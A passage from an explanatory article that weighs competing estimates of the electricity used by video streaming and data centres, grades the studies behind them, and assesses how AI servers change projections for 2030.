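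Even so, Ericsson found that ICT's electricity use grew only 1.4-fold between 2007 and 2023, while data traffic grew about 80-fold.

Malmodin's model also doesn't account for all the electricity networks use. When the Carbon Trust checked it against the energy use that a few operators reported, it accounted for about 60% of the total for fixed networks and 70% for mobile ones. If Kamiya's network figure also omits 40% of the electricity used, correcting it raises his total from 0.077 to 0.089 kWh, which makes little difference to the answer.

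Boundaries can matter much more than this, as the early estimates of 136 and 0.0064 kWh per gigabyte show. The higher figure is an estimate of the US internet's electricity use in 2000, 47 TWh, divided by 348 million gigabytes of traffic. Coroama and Hilty (2014) report in *Assessing Internet energy intensity* that Koomey and his colleagues deliberately counted too much equipment to get an upper limit. The lower figure came from a group that modelled the network from design principles and manufacturers' data. The most important boundary choice was whether to include end devices such as PCs and servers.

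Estimates for a single year differ widely too. For 2008, Coroama and Hilty list results of about 7, 1.8 and 0.39 kWh per gigabyte. The last two are based on the same traffic figure and differ only because one group of researchers estimated that the world's network equipment used 219 TWh of electricity and the other estimated 51 TWh.

All ten studies in that review divided electricity evenly over traffic. Coroama and Hilty thought it reasonable to count only the extra electricity instead, but recognized that this left open how to treat the fixed part. Researchers and companies still haven't settled on a method. Mytton, Lundén and Malmodin (2024), in *Network energy use not directly proportional to data volume*, present Malmodin's approach as more reliable. But Scope3, a company that publishes methods for measuring the emissions of digital media, dropped that approach for measurements from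 October 2025 to match an industry framework.

### Later estimates for an hour of video

The Carbon Trust's main estimate for Europe in 2020 is about 55 grams per hour, compared with Kamiya's 36. It is based on 0.188 kWh of electricity, 2.4 times his figure. The emissions estimates are closer than the electricity figures because Europe's electricity is cleaner than the world average mix that Kamiya used. On that world average mix, the Carbon Trust's hour would emit about 88 grams.

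Much of the extra electricity comes from the home router, at 0.071 kWh. A router draws about 10 watts, so the Carbon Trust is attributing seven hours of its electricity to one hour of viewing. The Carbon Trust allocates the router's electricity by data volume, and video uses a lot of data.

The Carbon Trust estimated 0.020 kWh for the rest of the network, almost the same as Kamiya's 0.018, even though it used the per-gigabyte method here. The Shift Project's 0.66 kWh was therefore far too high even by the per-gigabyte method it used, when that method is applied to recent data.

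The Carbon Trust's work isn't independent of Kamiya or of the industry. Netflix provided seed funding, and Kamiya, Koomey, Masanet and Malmodin all contributed or reviewed drafts, although the Carbon Trust kept editorial control. A 2021 study by the consultancy Carnstone is useful here because most of its sponsors were broadcast television networks and channels, which would benefit from a high figure for streaming. It still found only 0.109 kWh and 26 grams per hour in Europe. (Carnstone also runs a project on media companies' emissions to which Netflix belongs.)

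### Is the global total right?

The Shift Project's reports covered all online video, which it estimated caused more than 300 million tonnes of emissions in 2018. Laura Marks, a media scholar who has studied streaming's footprint at Simon Fraser University in Canada, defends that total. The university's *Final report, evidence brief, and best practices* (2021) puts streaming at 1.2–1.4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and says this corroborates the Shift Project.

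Marks's team combined engineers' estimates of streaming's electricity use, rough calculations of its own, and the electricity needed to move a gigabyte. That last figure is the one in dispute, so the corroboration is only partly independent. The team also wanted to include the electricity used to make devices and other equipment, which Kamiya left out. The two sides' estimates are still far apart. Kamiya put all digital technology at about 1.5% of global emissions, and if the team's estimate for video were right, that total would leave almost nothing for anything else.

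At the Shift Project's corrected figure of 0.4 kg per hour, the global total of 300 million tonnes a year corresponds to 750 billion hours of viewing, or roughly 2 billion hours a day. That is plausible, since people were watching a billion hours a day on YouTube alone. At Kamiya's 36 grams per hour, the same viewing would emit only about 27 million tonnes. The global total is therefore about as doubtful as the corrected hourly figure, even though the unit mistake barely affected the total.

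In an undated post, *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?*, Marks's project at Simon Fraser University accuses Kamiya of choosing an unusually efficient company, Netflix. This is a fair point about data centres, and Netflix also keeps copies of its videos close to viewers, so the data cross fewer networks. But the data must still travel the last stretch to the home, which accounts for 5 of the 6.5 watts in Malmodin's model. Marks's project is wrong to say that the bitrate error affected only devices. By the Shift Project's own account, the error multiplied the network part of the half-hour figure by eight.

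Marks's team has a stronger argument about growth. A small footprint per hour doesn't guarantee a small or stable total, because when streaming becomes cheaper and more efficient, people watch more of it, in higher quality, and companies build more capacity. Kamiya was worried about this too, and reported that Netflix's subscriptions grew 20% in 2019 while its electricity consumption grew 84%.

### What companies choose to report

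Keilbach (2025), a media scholar at Utrecht University, asks in *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming* who produces these figures and who benefits from them. She argues that the choice of boundary can produce the result a sponsor wants, though she doesn't accuse any of the studies of miscalculating. She also argues that a figure per hour makes the problem look small and shifts responsibility to individual viewers.

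Her main example is Netflix's reports, in which the company attributes 5% or less of its emissions to streaming. That figure covers only data centres. Netflix also reproduces the Carbon Trust's breakdown of the electricity used in streaming, in which equipment in viewers' homes accounts for 89%, but it leaves that equipment out of its own footprint.

Kamiya also relied on Netflix's figures for its electricity use, since outsiders have no other source, but they have little effect on his conclusion. If Netflix's data centres used ten times as much electricity as it reported, his total would rise from 0.077 to about 0.11 kWh per hour of streaming.

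Manufacturing matters more, but estimates of its share differ. Kamiya wrote that production causes about a third of a television's lifetime emissions, while Keilbach reports that Carnstone put the share at 80% for viewing devices. Applying those shares to all the devices in Kamiya's estimate gives about 25 or 70 grams per half hour, respectively, compared with the 1,600 grams in the headlines.

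## Which data-centre estimates hold up, and does AI change the verdict?

Estimates of data centres' current electricity use hold up well when they are based on equipment counts or operators' reports. Kamiya and Coroamă put the world total for 2023 at 300–380 TWh, excluding cryptocurrency mining, and the IEA's later figures fit that range. Forecasts, even careful ones, have been much less accurate. Data centres' electricity use has grown faster since 2018 than bottom-up modellers expected, and AI is only part of the reason.

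### Grading the studies

Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed more than 100 publications, nearly half of them released since January 2024. They separately graded the studies on a six-step scale from "low" to "very high", based on each study's method, data and how it filled gaps, then settled their differences by discussion.

The studies they graded "low" gave estimates of 480 to 2,000 TWh for 2023. Those graded "high" gave 210 to 440 TWh, and their main scenarios averaged 335 TWh.

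They found that a study's method predicted its grade well, which is unsurprising because method was one of the things they graded. More interestingly, the author's employer made little difference. Low grades went to authors at Huawei, McMaster University and the Shift Project, and high ones to authors at Berkeley Lab, the IEA and Ericsson. Peer review didn't guarantee a high grade either, since five of the nine peer-reviewed global estimates got "low" or "low-medium".

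The two authors did not simply reward low numbers. They gave a "high" grade to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centres and chip shipments, although its projections for 2030 run from 725 to 2,100 TWh.

Mytton and Ashtine reached a similar view of extrapolations in 2022, before the AI boom. Their review is useful outside support, though both reviews cover many of the same papers and start from the same three-way classification of methods.

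### Three routes to 300–380 TWh

Kamiya and Coroamă worked out the total for 2023 in three ways:

| Starting point | Range (TWh) | Central estimate (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Global studies graded "high" | 210–440 | 335 |
| Sum of regional estimates | 290–470 | 360 |
| Reports from 60 large operators | 300–380 | 340 |

The regional sum includes 120–195 TWh for the United States, 70–130 TWh for China and 55–80 TWh for Europe. China's figure is uncertain. The 70–130 TWh range comes from an IEA analysis that used operators' reports and hardware shipments. Other published estimates for 2020 to 2023 run from 150 to 270 TWh, but some may include 5G mobile networks.

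The 60 operators used 320 TWh across their whole businesses in 2023, and Kamiya and Coroamă attribute about 200 TWh of that to data centres. They assumed these companies hold 70–90% of the market for very large data centres and "colocation" sites, which rent space to other firms. Scaling up to the whole market gives 220–285 TWh. Adding 71 TWh for companies' in-house data centres and 10–20 TWh for the remaining types brings the total to 300–380 TWh.

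The three routes are less independent than they look. The 71 TWh figure is Masanet and colleagues' estimate for 2018, which Kamiya and Coroamă assumed had not changed. Several of the "high" global studies, including one by the International Telecommunication Union, also use Berkeley Lab's model of American data centres. The final range is the overlap of all three ranges, and it matches the narrowest. The regional range of 290–470 TWh probably reflects the uncertainty better.

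Kamiya was also rating some of his own work. The pair rated his 2024 study of the EU "high", along with several estimates from the IEA, his former employer. But they rated one of the IEA's 2024 estimates only "medium", and they think the agency misread de Vries's 2023 forecast of AI's electricity use, mistaking each year's growth for the total.

The grade for the EU study makes little difference to the world figure. A rival bottom-up study by the Environment Agency Austria and the Borderstep Institute, graded "medium-high", estimated 77 TWh for the EU and UK in 2018 and projected 93 TWh for 2025. Using a 2023 value interpolated from those two figures would raise the world total by a little over 20 TWh, or about 6%.

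The operators' reports rule out the highest estimates. If data centres had used 2,000 TWh in 2023, these 60 companies would account for only a tenth of it, even though they include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the largest Chinese operators. The lowest of the "low" estimates, 480 TWh, is harder to dismiss because the regional sum reaches 470 TWh.

Later IEA figures support the same conclusion. The agency estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, after five years of 12% annual growth, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Subtracting one year's growth gives about 370 TWh for 2023. This check is not fully independent, because Coroamă, Koomey and Kamiya all commented on drafts of the IEA's 2026 report.

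### The end of the plateau

Kamiya and Coroamă say that efficiency gains no longer offset the growth in demand. An increase from 205 TWh in 2018 to 300–380 TWh in 2023 would mean that data-centre energy use grew by 8–13% a year, compared with 0.7% a year between 2010 and 2018.

The growth rate depends on the starting point. If Borderstep was right that data centres already used 310–330 TWh in 2018, their use hardly grew. But the 60 operators' data centres doubled their electricity use over those five years, adding about 100 TWh. Electricity use at all other data centres would have had to fall by nearly as much to keep the total flat.

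Berkeley Lab's US estimates show how badly a bottom-up forecast can miss a change like this. In 2016 its researchers estimated that American data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014, and projected 73 TWh for 2020 if current trends continued. Their 2024 report estimated 2023 use at nearly 180 TWh. Growing from 73 to 180 TWh in three years would take an increase of about 35% a year, so consumption had probably passed 73 TWh well before the end of 2020.

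AI accounts for less than half of the difference. AI servers used about 40 TWh in 2023, and everything else used around 140 TWh, still nearly twice the 2020 projection. Demand for ordinary computing had also begun to grow faster than its efficiency. Berkeley Lab's latest update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), likewise attributes the growth since 2018 to both AI and conventional servers.

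Exaggerated estimates still appear, though. In June 2024 Boston Consulting Group estimated that American data centres would use 325 TWh that year. Smith and colleagues now put the figure at 192 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă had graded the consultancy's report "low", partly because they thought it greatly overestimated how busy the equipment was.

### How much electricity can AI companies afford to use?

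To judge forecasts for AI, Kamiya and Coroamă calculated how many chips a given amount of electricity would run and what those chips would cost. Over a year, 100 TWh is a constant 11.4 gigawatts. Nvidia's B200 AI accelerator, a chip built for the calculations AI models need, has a rated power of one kilowatt, so 100 TWh would run 11.4 million of them at full power all year. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $340 billion.

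Kamiya and Coroamă considered a $500 billion American target for AI investment over five years. If all of it went on chips, the chips would use 146 TWh a year. If the United States has half of the world's AI computing, the worldwide totals would be about $1 trillion and 300 TWh a year. Forecasts of 700–900 TWh for AI in 2030 would require $2.4–3.1 trillion of chips. They judged those forecasts unrealistic and expected 200–400 TWh, up from 30–50 TWh in 2023.

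Estimating what the chips would cost is a good way to catch extreme forecasts. RAND, an American research organisation, projected that AI data centres could reach 327 gigawatts of capacity by 2030. Filling that capacity with one-kilowatt chips would cost almost $10 trillion.

But spending is set to exceed the $1 trillion assumption. Five technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that it will rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring the two-year total to at least $1.1 trillion.

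Not all of this money buys AI chips. It also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. Suppose the five companies keep spending $700 billion a year until 2030, for a total of $3.9 trillion from 2025. The limit then depends on the share that goes on AI chips:

| Share spent on AI chips | Spending on chips, 2025–2030 | Electricity at full power (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | $1.3 trillion | 380 |
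| Half | $1.95 trillion | 570 |
| Two thirds | $2.6 trillion | 760 |

These calculations leave out other companies' spending and assume that every chip bought since 2025 will still be running in 2030. Even so, cost alone no longer seems to rule out 700 TWh.

The calculation also omits the power used by cooling and the rest of the server, so it isn't strictly a ceiling. But it assumes that every chip runs at full power all year, which far overstates their use.

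In Smith and colleagues' main scenario, a server with four GPUs draws an average of just over two kilowatts, including its other components. That is a little over half a kilowatt per GPU, or about 0.6 kilowatts with cooling. The average is this low because servers that answer users' requests need enough capacity for the busiest periods and run well below full load the rest of the time. Kamiya and Coroamă's one kilowatt per GPU is therefore still generous, despite what it leaves out. At 0.6 kilowatts, the middle row of the table falls from 570 to about 340 TWh, back within their range.

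That result is sensitive to assumptions nobody has measured well. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle AI servers may use much more power than laboratory tests suggest. If idle power is 30% of the maximum instead of 20%, and the servers are somewhat busier, average power rises by 28%.

### The newest projections for 2030

Smith and colleagues project that data centres in the United States will use 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521–843 TWh), or 11.8% of the country's electricity. AI servers account for 55% of the 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh before cooling, which is close to the top of the range Kamiya and Coroamă expected for the whole world.

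If the United States has half of the world's AI computing, the global figure is around 700 TWh, at the bottom of the range that Kamiya and Coroamă rejected. But doubling the American figure probably gives too high a total, because Smith and colleagues had no data on where companies such as Google install their custom AI chips and counted all of them as American.

The IEA's 2025 report projected that US data centres would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's figure is about 50% higher, although the two groups use similar bottom-up methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments, which even specialists struggle to forecast. Across successive datasets, the market research company IDC cut the number of AI chips it expected to be shipped in 2030 by as much as half. Expected revenue rose over the same period because manufacturers were moving to fewer,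 more powerful and more expensive chips.

The IEA's own projections for the world have changed a lot as well:

| Date of the IEA's projection | Data centres' electricity use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 515 |
| April 2025 | about 945 |
| April 2026 | 950 |
| November 2026 | about 1,000 |

The 2024 projection ranged from 405 to 685 TWh, so even its upper end was far below the figure the agency published the following year. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and will probably pass 515 TWh in 2026. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the latest figure comes from the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026*.

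The IEA thinks shortages make much faster growth less likely in the next few years. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, for instance, may last at least until the end of 2027. The IEA sees more room for higher demand after 2030.

Kamiya and Coroamă estimated that data centres would use 600–800 TWh in 2030 if growth continued at 8–13% a year, and 1,100–1,400 TWh if AI pushed growth to 20%. Growth was 17% in 2025. It would have to slow to an average of about 10.5% a year for use to be 800 TWh in 2030.

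These figures also go beyond the pair's five-year limit on projections. They count that limit from the baseline data, and their baseline was 2023, seven years before 2030. They did present the result as what would happen "if these trends continue", and they recommend "what if" scenarios for this kind of uncertainty. Such a limit doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection looked only four years past its publication date and still missed the change.

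### Was Andrae right after all?

In 2020, Andrae projected 974 TWh for 2030 in his expected case, almost the same as the IEA's current projection. His expected case for 2025 was 412 TWh, about 15% below the IEA's current estimate. That is a respectable result, and much more accurate than the bottom-up group's projection for 2023.

The match is weak evidence for his method, though. His 2019 and 2020 forecasts for 2030 ranged from 366 to 1,929 TWh, so one of them was likely to be close to a later estimate. That later estimate is also a forecast, and actual use in 2030 is not yet known.

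The projections also differ in why electricity use grows. Andrae's model based its projection on data traffic, while the current projections rise mainly because companies are installing AI servers. A written answer from an AI model contains very little data, however much computing it took to produce. His model had no way to represent that computing, and it could have reached 974 TWh without an AI boom.

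AI has made energy intensity even less reliable as a basis for forecasts. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, so a year-old figure could be ten times too high. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But generating video or running AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per request than a simple text query. Multiplying today's figure for a text query by the expected number of requests could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate future electricity use.

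Andrae's warning that others were expecting too much from future efficiency gains has held up better than his traffic model. Electricity use in conventional data centres was already rising before AI servers made up much of the total, and it has kept rising since.
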